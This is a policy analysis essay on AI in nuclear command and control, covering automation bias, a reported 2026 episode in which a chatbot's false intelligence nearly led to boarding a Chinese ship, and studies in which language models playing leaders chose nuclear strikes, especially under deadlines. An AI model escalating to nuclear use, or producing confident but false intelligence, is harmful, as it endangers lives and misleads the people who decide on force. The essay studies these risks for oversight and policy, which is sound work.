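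Current AI models handle many unfamiliar problems well, but even with good general reasoning they can't know what their sensors would report during the first real attack. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), overstates this risk when he expects AI to fail "catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis because it can't adapt to situations outside its training data. The article also warns that a system might work well for years in peacetime and fail only in a crisis. Its good record would then make people less likely to question it.

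An opponent could also deceive the system by feeding false data to the sensors or, as Shanahan fears, by circulating faked audio or video of leaders. Even if staff recognized the deception, checking it could use up the minutes the software had saved.

### Automation bias

A person is a useful check on a machine only if they sometimes disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, makes disagreement less likely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says the resulting harms have ranged from false legal accusations to deaths.

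The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the effect in a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today (2000), they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one group an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people who had only the instruments. Users of the aid followed its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

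An aid can have this effect and still improve average performance. *Automation*, a report on a simulator comparison of this kind, found that people with the aid did modestly better when it worked. Suppose people notice 97 percent of events on their own, 99 percent with a working aid and 59 percent when the aid fails. If it fails on one event in 100, they notice 98.6 percent overall, so anyone judging by the average would recommend the aid. But in nuclear command, a single failure, such as a false missile warning, could matter more than all the successes.

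Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerized cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made accountable, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A warning-center officer with such a false memory might report a second confirmation that never existed.

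The aids in these experiments were much simpler than current AI, but newer research on language models suggests a similar pattern. Defense One (2026) describes a study by researchers at the Wharton business school, who found that users spend less and less time checking the AI's results. Users even relied on the AI's judgment when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Training may help, since Horowitz reports that he and the political scientist Lauren Kahn found overconfidence in AI among people with little knowledge and experience of it.

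The best-known military example of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz attributes the shootings to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Tornado's identification signal had also failed, so automation bias was not the only cause.

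Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, which should have made the crews more suspicious of apparent threats, but they had trained mainly to respond to threats quickly.

A longer deadline doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of mistake. From about 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the advisory board review that Sankaran quotes about Perroots, the model combined about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data. It scored Soviet strength against an American score fixed at 100. A Soviet score below 40 would have meant dangerous inferiority, and by 1984 the score was about 45.

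The model was supposed to give Soviet leaders early warning that the United States might be tempted to attack. KGB officers abroad also had orders to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government offices, and some sent alarming reports that they didn't believe themselves. The leaders had months to correct the error, but much of the new information reflected the fear that had led them to ask for it. Historians still disagree about how much the leaders relied on VRYAN and how close the two sides came to war.

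### Using the saved time to act sooner

Commanders may use the time AI saves to act sooner rather than to think longer. In the missile example, the president could still take only eight minutes to decide, and the order would go out at minute 20 instead of minute 23. Planners might prefer this because some warheads could arrive early or some communications could fail. If the opponent expected a quicker launch, it might try to strike faster too, and both sides would lose the time they had gained.

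The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington nonprofit, warns that states could shorten their decision timelines as they rush to automate. Armed forces have used much of the time saved in conventional targeting to strike more targets, which gives some support to this worry. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, officials also ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence because they wanted to move quickly. Leaders would presumably be more careful with nuclear weapons, but they would also be under more pressure.

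### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the analysis look more reliable than it was.

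The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. The published accounts don't name these officials, and Keating says it isn't known exactly how they found the error. They may have been following a required check, or someone may have become suspicious. A required check would be much more reassuring, because it would probably work again.

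CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. Three senators asked for investigations, but the material they released did not independently establish what had happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

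The episode fits Shanahan's warning a year earlier that AI used outside nuclear command could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing. He recommended that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure might have led someone to check the ship report sooner. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

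AI probably saved the analyst some time, but the people further up the chain of command had to spend time finding the mistake. They could spend an hour rereading the evidence because a cargo ship at 15 knots would have moved only 15 nautical miles in that time, whereas a missile would have landed.

### When AI adds time and when it removes it

AI gives leaders more time to decide if it shortens a slow step and they use the time saved to look for mistakes. For missile warning, this means still waiting for data from a second kind of sensor and letting people see the evidence behind an assessment. In a conventional war, the extra time helps only if the damage also gives some clue about the attacker's aim. Communications and forces that can survive an attack add the most time, because they let leaders postpone the decision.

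AI gives leaders less time to decide if an opponent's faster attacks take away more time than faster analysis saves, or if commanders treat an earlier warning as a reason to fire earlier. It also leaves less time if staff spend longer checking its errors than they would have spent doing the work themselves. These dangers are greatest for states that could lose their nuclear weapons if they wait. A country with 20 missiles at known sites might gain the same three minutes as the United States, but it would have much more reason to use that time to launch sooner.

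## What wargames and simulations show

Researchers use wargames because they cannot observe a fast war between modern nuclear powers. In a wargame, players act as a country's leaders in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Researchers also use language models as players. To test the argument about speed, a game would have to make players fear a rapid defeat, or fear for their nuclear command, and then let them automate that command. The closest game used human players and the threat of a cyberattack.

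### A threat to nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on one wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams. Most players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbor had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbor invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces.

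Each team was randomly assigned to one of four scenarios. In the first, the enemy had a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the team from launching its nuclear weapons. In the second, the team had such a weapon to use against the enemy. In the third, both sides had one, and in the fourth, neither did.

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 21 percent of the teams with only the cyber weapon did, and so did 11 percent of those with both the weapon and the weakness. None of the other teams did. Overall, 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about the same size, that is roughly nine teams, all from the half that had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, all nine would come from that half about once in 500 times (0.5 to the 9th power).

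These results contradict the common fear that a state will fire its nuclear weapons before it loses control of them. In the second scenario, the teams with only the weakness were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Nearly half of their players said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear use, some because they doubted that their weapons would still work.

But many teams with a vulnerable command system decided to predelegate launch authority or automate launch. Schneider and colleagues quote several of these teams' plans but don't say how many teams made this choice. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, and another would bring its command to "an autonomous level". A team that chose predelegation told lower commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Yet another planned to announce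 that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war".

That last plan came closest of any in these games to the argument about speed, because it connected automatic nuclear use to conventional defeat. However, the sites' authority might have belonged to their crews, and the team may have been planning a bluff, since it put the word "announce" in quotation marks. Three of the four plans seem to have been partly messages to the enemy, which fits the decision model above, in which most of the benefit of automation comes from deterring an attack.

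Automation had no downside for these teams. They could have the system the same afternoon without building it, and it couldn't launch by mistake because nobody played the enemy or worked out the consequences of each plan. Real leaders would have more reason to hesitate before automating, but they would also be much more frightened.

In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 percent of those that also had the weakness. They did so even though their instructions said it was unclear how long the effect would last. About 30 percent of the teams without such a weapon wrote one into their plans. Nineteen teams combined a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command with other attacks on its nuclear forces. Real attackers would probably be more cautious, because these players did not have to fear retaliation.

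Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the threat extreme. They say one cyberattack could have such an effect only on a highly centralized command system with few backups. That probably describes some smaller nuclear powers better than the United States. A later paper, *Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, argues that highly centralized command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

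### Offering players a faster machine

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier RAND game with autonomous conventional forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and to signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. One game can't show how often either would happen, and the report recommends wargaming more scenarios.

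In the fall of 2025, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game that tested how far players would trust a fast machine. A journalist who took part describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players, who included congressional staffers and China specialists, acted as senior Chinese military leaders during a standoff with the United States near Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the area and could respond faster than any human.

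The system had assessed ships and aircraft with 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been in combat. Every group chose a setting that required a human order before firing, and kept it no matter how dangerous the crisis became. In the game's script, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway.

People who won't let a machine fire a ship's defenses on its own would presumably be even less willing to let one launch nuclear weapons. But these players could still give the order themselves, whereas leaders who automate retaliation do so in case they are dead or cut off. The game is therefore better evidence of how people respond to machine speed than of how they respond to the threat of decapitation. The evidence also comes from only one participant's account, and the players were Americans imagining how Chinese leaders would think.

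The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which NATO defense attachés played against an AI-run opponent in an Arctic crisis, to test whether the AI could behave like a believable state. The European Leadership Network (2026) simulated a nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information to study how human and machine biases interact. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, participants discussed AI in nuclear command in four imagined futures. None of these exercises was designed to compare a fast war with a slow one.

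### Language models with a deadline

Language models can play many more wargames than people can. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used them to run eight countries in a simulation. All five models they tested escalated, even from a neutral start, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes that nuclear use was rare.

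*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested later models and found far more nuclear escalation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that escalated further gained territory. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

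The 95 percent figure may overstate nuclear use because it counts every action at or above the level of a limited strike, including two higher levels that are only threats against cities. The rules also encouraged nuclear use, because threats against cities gained their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon.

Nine games had no deadline other than a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in only one of six appearances (counting both sides when it played itself) and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Claude escalated about equally far with and without a deadline.

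Two games ended exactly at the deadline, when a side that was about to lose launched nuclear strikes. This resembles the "gamble for resurrection" that Schwartz and Horowitz expect from a losing leader. James Acton, quoted in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, similarly warns that a rapid American victory in a war over Taiwan could put pressure on China to use nuclear weapons right away. In all of these cases, the leader orders the strike without automating any part of nuclear command.

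The effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario, because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and most of those scenarios also pointed players toward nuclear weapons.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt said about nuclear weapons | Highest levels GPT-5.2 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | Nothing | One or several tactical strikes |
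| Standoff | 12 turns | Both sides had them nearby, and one side had to rely on them | Threats against cities |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | "All options must be considered" | Several tactical strikes; all-out war by accident |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | Success required "decisive nuclear action" | Final warning; all-out war by accident |

The race for minerals is the cleanest test because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in both games it played there, which suggests that the deadline mattered. But two games is a very small sample, and the prompt also told players that the side behind at turn 15 would lose everything.

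These deadlines also didn't shorten decision time. A model could reason for as long on the last turn as on the first. But nothing after the last turn counted, so the enemy couldn't retaliate and nobody had to govern a ruined country. A leader losing a real war in four days would have less time to think, but would still have to consider what happened afterward.

Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. In the accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, but a rule that simulated accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Under that rule, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the player intended. At 10 percent, a side that took ten such actions would have a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. The accident rates are invented,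 but they illustrate how deliberate escalation creates more opportunities for accidental escalation.

### Losing, level or winning

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) isolated the effect of losing on the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nine models each advised an imaginary country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only their country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. Touchent varied how much of the resource each side controlled and ran each version 30 times. The table gives the percentage of English runs in which each model launched.

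| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Looming defeat had the clearest effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which launched in nearly every losing run and in none of the others. Most of the other models launched whether or not they were losing, so losing could hardly make them launch more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 launched less often when it was losing than when the sides were level.

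The prompt made launching very attractive. It said the leadership expected to win, and it didn't mention any victims. The enemy also couldn't retaliate, whereas a state losing to another nuclear power has to fear retaliation.

The language of the prompt also had a large effect. When Touchent used Japanese, Claude Opus launched in 43 percent of the losing runs instead of 90 percent. Telling Claude Sonnet to write out its reasoning in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 percent. Because these effects are so large, a launch rate applies to a particular combination of model and prompt, and is weak evidence of how models respond to defeat in general.

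### One model, three sets of rules

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in which real nuclear-armed states were the decision-makers, and offered five choices ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. They asked each question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, although nuclear threats were much more common.

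They also tested the effect of danger by adding statements that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by about four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models and had no clear effect on the others. The change in GPT-5.2 under Payne's deadlines was much larger.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so it is possible to compare how the same model behaved under different rules.

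| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice, real countries, no score | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns, territory decides | Reached that level in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, territory decides | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | One choice, certain victory, no retaliation | 100 percent of runs in English |

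*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that AI models escalate in wargames because of the goals they are given, not because of their dispositions. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. Their AI players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, had instead blamed training data full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory.

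League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Goals probably don't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.2 was playing to win territory in all of Payne's games, yet mostly accepted defeat when there was no deadline.

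### Comparing models with people

Nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of Payne's games and by 9 percent of human teams, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Each human team made one decision in the second scenario, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding each turn. If each of those 31 or so decisions had an independent 9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 95 percent of the games would include at least one. The two figures therefore provide almost no evidence about how models and people differ. They also don't prove that the two are equally restrained, since the scenarios were different and real decisions aren't independent. Better evidence comes from Max Lamparth and colleagues, who in 2024 compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

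The model studies also can't show whether anyone would automate a launch, because none of them offered that choice. It isn't among Payne's 30 actions, the five answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, or the levels of pressure in Touchent's game. A model that recommends a nuclear strike is acting as an impatient leader or adviser, not as one deciding whether to give up control to a machine.

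These studies are more useful as warnings about AI advice. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. In the benchmark, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time. On about a quarter of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know how easily the answer could change, and automation bias would make the leader less likely to ask again.

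Payne's results also suggest that testing could mislead a military. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it safely restrained. Companies have released newer models since these studies, so the rates may already be out of date, but models still need to be tested under different kinds of pressure.

### An experiment that would test the claim

No published game appears to have directly tested whether a faster conventional war makes players automate nuclear launch. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach argues for using wargames to study the nuclear dangers of AI, including shorter decision times. A direct test would need teams of officials and military officers playing the leaders of a nuclear-armed state, with half the teams facing defeat in three days and half in three weeks. Both groups would have to lose the same territory and the same number of troops, so that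 the faster war was not also a worse defeat.

Within each half, the enemy would attack the leaders and nuclear command of some teams but not those of others. This would separate the fear of losing quickly from the fear of decapitation. The researchers could also tell only some teams that AI was the reason for the enemy's speed, to see whether AI matters apart from speed.

The game would have to begin in peacetime to give teams time to build an automated launch system. Teams would read intelligence about the enemy and divide a limited budget among submarines, backup communications, conventional forces and automation. Once the war began, they would have to make decisions within real time limits. They could switch on whatever they had built, predelegate launch authority, launch on warning, negotiate, make threats or do nothing. Without the full range of choices, a team might pick automation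 only because no other option offered was quick enough. The game would also need false alarms and occasional mistaken launches by automated systems, followed by rounds in which the players faced the consequences.

Such a test would be expensive because it would need many teams. If 5 percent of teams would choose automated launch in the slow war and 15 percent in the fast one, researchers would need about 280 teams to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many as Schneider and colleagues had. Language models could play the game first to expose flaws in the rules, but they couldn't replace the officials.

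If more teams automated in the fast war even when the enemy spared their leaders and nuclear command, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim about rapid defeat. If speed mattered only for teams whose command was under attack, the pressure to automate would come from attacks on leaders and command, and a state could relieve much of it by protecting its leaders and communications.

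## What nuclear-armed states are building and promising

If fear of a fast conventional defeat were already pushing states hard toward automating nuclear command, their current programs should show some sign of it. A state might build automated launch systems, authorize more commanders to fire on their own, or move toward launch on warning. Its officials might also cite the speed of conventional war as a reason for a quicker nuclear posture. Such a statement would matter most as evidence, because fear of a nuclear first strike could also explain any of the other steps.

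Outsiders can see warning radars in satellite photographs and read many doctrines and budgets. But predelegation may consist of a few sealed letters, and a state could hide an automated launch system for years, so finding no evidence of one is only mildly reassuring. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has built such a system, and a 40 percent chance that the news would have leaked by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate only to about 6 percent.

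### The United States

The American program is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the United States is converting its Cold War command system from analog to digital technology. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernizing nuclear command and early warning would cost about $79 billion over ten years. The purchases include new warning satellites, airborne command posts, and aircraft to relay orders to submarines. These help a living president get an order through, which reduces the need for automated launch.

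AI is a growing part of the program. At an Air Force conference in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed planning for the command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said that AI "has to be part of" the next command system and that speed was "probably the most critical thing". *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that Neuman wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a launch order when an enemy had compromised some channels, which he said a human operator would not be able to work out.

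The officers on that panel described different roles for the human. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapons. Neuman said the human in the loop should "really just be" there to make sure the data was right. The two roles are compatible, but checking the data is the job that automation bias makes hardest.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs US nuclear forces, gave a more specific example. If a president asked how to carry out a plan, Cotton wanted to answer in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. By March 2026 his successor described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear AI was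 "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although projects such as cyber defense of nuclear command were continuing. The two descriptions are compatible, since a headquarters can depend on AI to sort data while the Pentagon spends most of its effort elsewhere.

None of these officers argued that the United States needed AI in nuclear command because it might quickly lose a conventional war. Neuman did say the country would lose if it ignored AI, but his reason was the amount of data and the need to process it quickly.

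The program could still make a fast conventional war more dangerous by tying conventional and nuclear forces together. Cotton said in 2024 that AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Hays writes that the new nuclear command must fit the Pentagon's wider effort to link sensors and commanders across the services. Shared software would be a new form of entanglement. An enemy that hacked a targeting network to slow down conventional strikes might unintentionally break into a system that also supported nuclear planning.

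### American law

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, and Cotton repeated the commitment to the Senate in March 2025. A later administration can drop this policy, so supporters have tried to put it into law.

Section 1638 of the defense act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, lists the section under the title "Sense of Congress" and summarizes it as a statement of policy, so it tells the Pentagon what Congress wants without forbidding anything. Encode, a campaign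 group that helped develop the section, overstates the section's effect when it says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorization "firmly under human control".

The wording might also allow software to send a launch order. In Lowther and McGiffin's design for an American "Dead Hand", the president chooses responses in advance and software matches an attack to one of them. If the software then sent the order to missile crews who turned their keys, a lawyer could argue that the president had made the decision and that people had taken positive action to carry it out.

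Congress is considering a stronger rule in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act for 2027, which would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This would close most of the gap, because it is hard to match an attack to a response without in effect deciding to launch. The draft wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Her bill also classes any use of AI in nuclear command as "high-consequence" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

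The Senate committee finished its draft on June 10, but on July 23 the Senate withdrew a motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026). According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The House committee's text mostly told the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous weapons, but President Trump had already ordered a rewrite in June. The exact wording of the law now matters more because the Pentagon has begun requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

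### Russia

Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 is the clearest official document connecting fast nonnuclear attack to nuclear use. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to reliable information that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia. The new version also allows one when there is reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the border, even though these may carry only conventional warheads. It also lowers the threshold for nuclear use against a conventional attack, from a threat to the existence of the state to a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

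Russia's doctrine describes when the country may use nuclear weapons but leaves the decision to the president. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night without provoking nuclear use. A machine programmed with the doctrine's new clause might already have launched a nuclear weapon, depending on how its designers defined "massive". The vague wording helps Moscow frighten opponents while leaving the president free to ignore an attack, a freedom that automated launch would remove.

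Evidence about automation in Russia today is much thinner. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved. Neither established how much of it ran without people. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev taunted Trump by mentioning the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel, but he revealed nothing about the system. Trump said he had ordered two submarines to move in response.

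Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. After people launch it, the torpedo would probably have to navigate and avoid obstacles on its own, with little or no contact with its owners. At 100 kilometers an hour, it would need 80 hours to cover 8,000 kilometers. A ballistic missile also steers itself, but only for half an hour. Leaders might end the war during those 80 hours and want to recall the torpedo, but the order would be difficult to deliver.

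When Putin unveiled Poseidon in 2018, he presented it as a reply to American missile defenses. Russia's conventional inferiority, which Horowitz emphasizes, may also be a motive, but the stated aim of getting a retaliatory strike through has little to do with the pace of a conventional war.

### China

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and it kept most warheads apart from their missiles. It now appears to be moving toward launch on warning. *The Science of Military Strategy*, an influential Chinese military textbook, said in 2013 that China could fire after confirming a nuclear missile attack and before the warheads landed. In 2019 Putin said that Russia was helping China build an early-warning system.

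The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military describes satellites that can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, with a warning reaching a command center in three to four minutes. A missile from the continental United States would then still be about 26 minutes away. The report also estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. The Pentagon has an interest in making China look threatening, but independent analysts found the same silo fields in commercial satellite images in 2021. Because the silos are fixed and their locations are known, they add to the appeal of launch on warning.

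A missed attack may worry Chinese experts more than a false alarm. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe a fear of "false negatives", in which sensors fail to detect a fast, precise and stealthy strike. They say such fears can drive wider and faster use of AI and autonomy. Lora Saalman, one of the four authors, made this argument about China in 2018. Because the feared strike may be conventional, the argument is close to the one that faster conventional warfare creates pressure to automate nuclear command.

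China's case still only partly fits the argument that faster conventional warfare creates pressure to automate nuclear command. Chinese experts fear losing their nuclear forces to a strike they didn't see, which is different from fearing a rapid defeat on the battlefield. The interest in launch on warning also dates from at least 2013, well before AI sped up targeting. Some Chinese experts also distrust AI in nuclear control systems. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar who warned that opaque AI in these systems would make people doubt its decisions in an emergency.

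A Chinese warning system designed above all to avoid false negatives would produce more false alarms. If its sensors scored every suspicious event from 0 to 100 for how much it resembled an attack, lowering the alarm threshold from 90 to 70 would catch more stealthy missiles but also flag more civilian rockets and sensor faults. A state that plans to retaliate after absorbing an attack can accept a high threshold, but once it relies on launch on warning, it has to decide whether it fears missed attacks or false alarms more.

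### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, and neither is known to rely on launch on warning. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter of last resort from the prime minister. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI.

India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and is adding missile submarines. It also stores newer missiles in sealed canisters, which allow a quicker launch and may mean some carry warheads in peacetime. In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to create a new commander for its strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. On paper, this concentrates control rather than spreading it as predelegation would.

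| State | Automated launch | Launch on warning | Predelegation | Conventional speed as a stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None known | Longstanding option | Past practice, present unknown | No |
| Russia | Perimeter, probably with officers deciding | Longstanding option | Unknown | Partly, in the clause on massive air attack |
| China | None known | Moving toward it | None known | Partly, in experts' fear of missing a strike |
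| Britain | None known | Not known to rely on it | Sealed letters | No |
| France | None known | Not known to rely on it | Unknown | No |
| India | None known | Not known to rely on it | Unknown | No |
| Pakistan | None known | Not known to rely on it | Officially none | Yes, for short-range weapons |

North Korea's law promises an "automatic" strike, but this would be another standing order that people would probably carry out. Israel doesn't officially confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so outsiders know almost nothing about how it commands them.

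### What states have promised

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes the promise unusually broad, since it could cover assessing a missile warning as well as ordering a launch.

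Getting more countries to adopt this wording has been difficult. In February 2023 the United States included it in a draft declaration on military AI, then removed it before other governments endorsed the text that November. About 60 governments accepted similar language at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, but China didn't.

Two months later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. Section 1638 instead concerns the human actions that carry out the decision, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes it as the same policy as the Lima statement. Both are narrower than the 2022 promise, which also covered "informing"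 the decision.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions aren't binding. Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also limited, because they adopt their final documents by consensus and a single state can block one, as Russia did in 2022.

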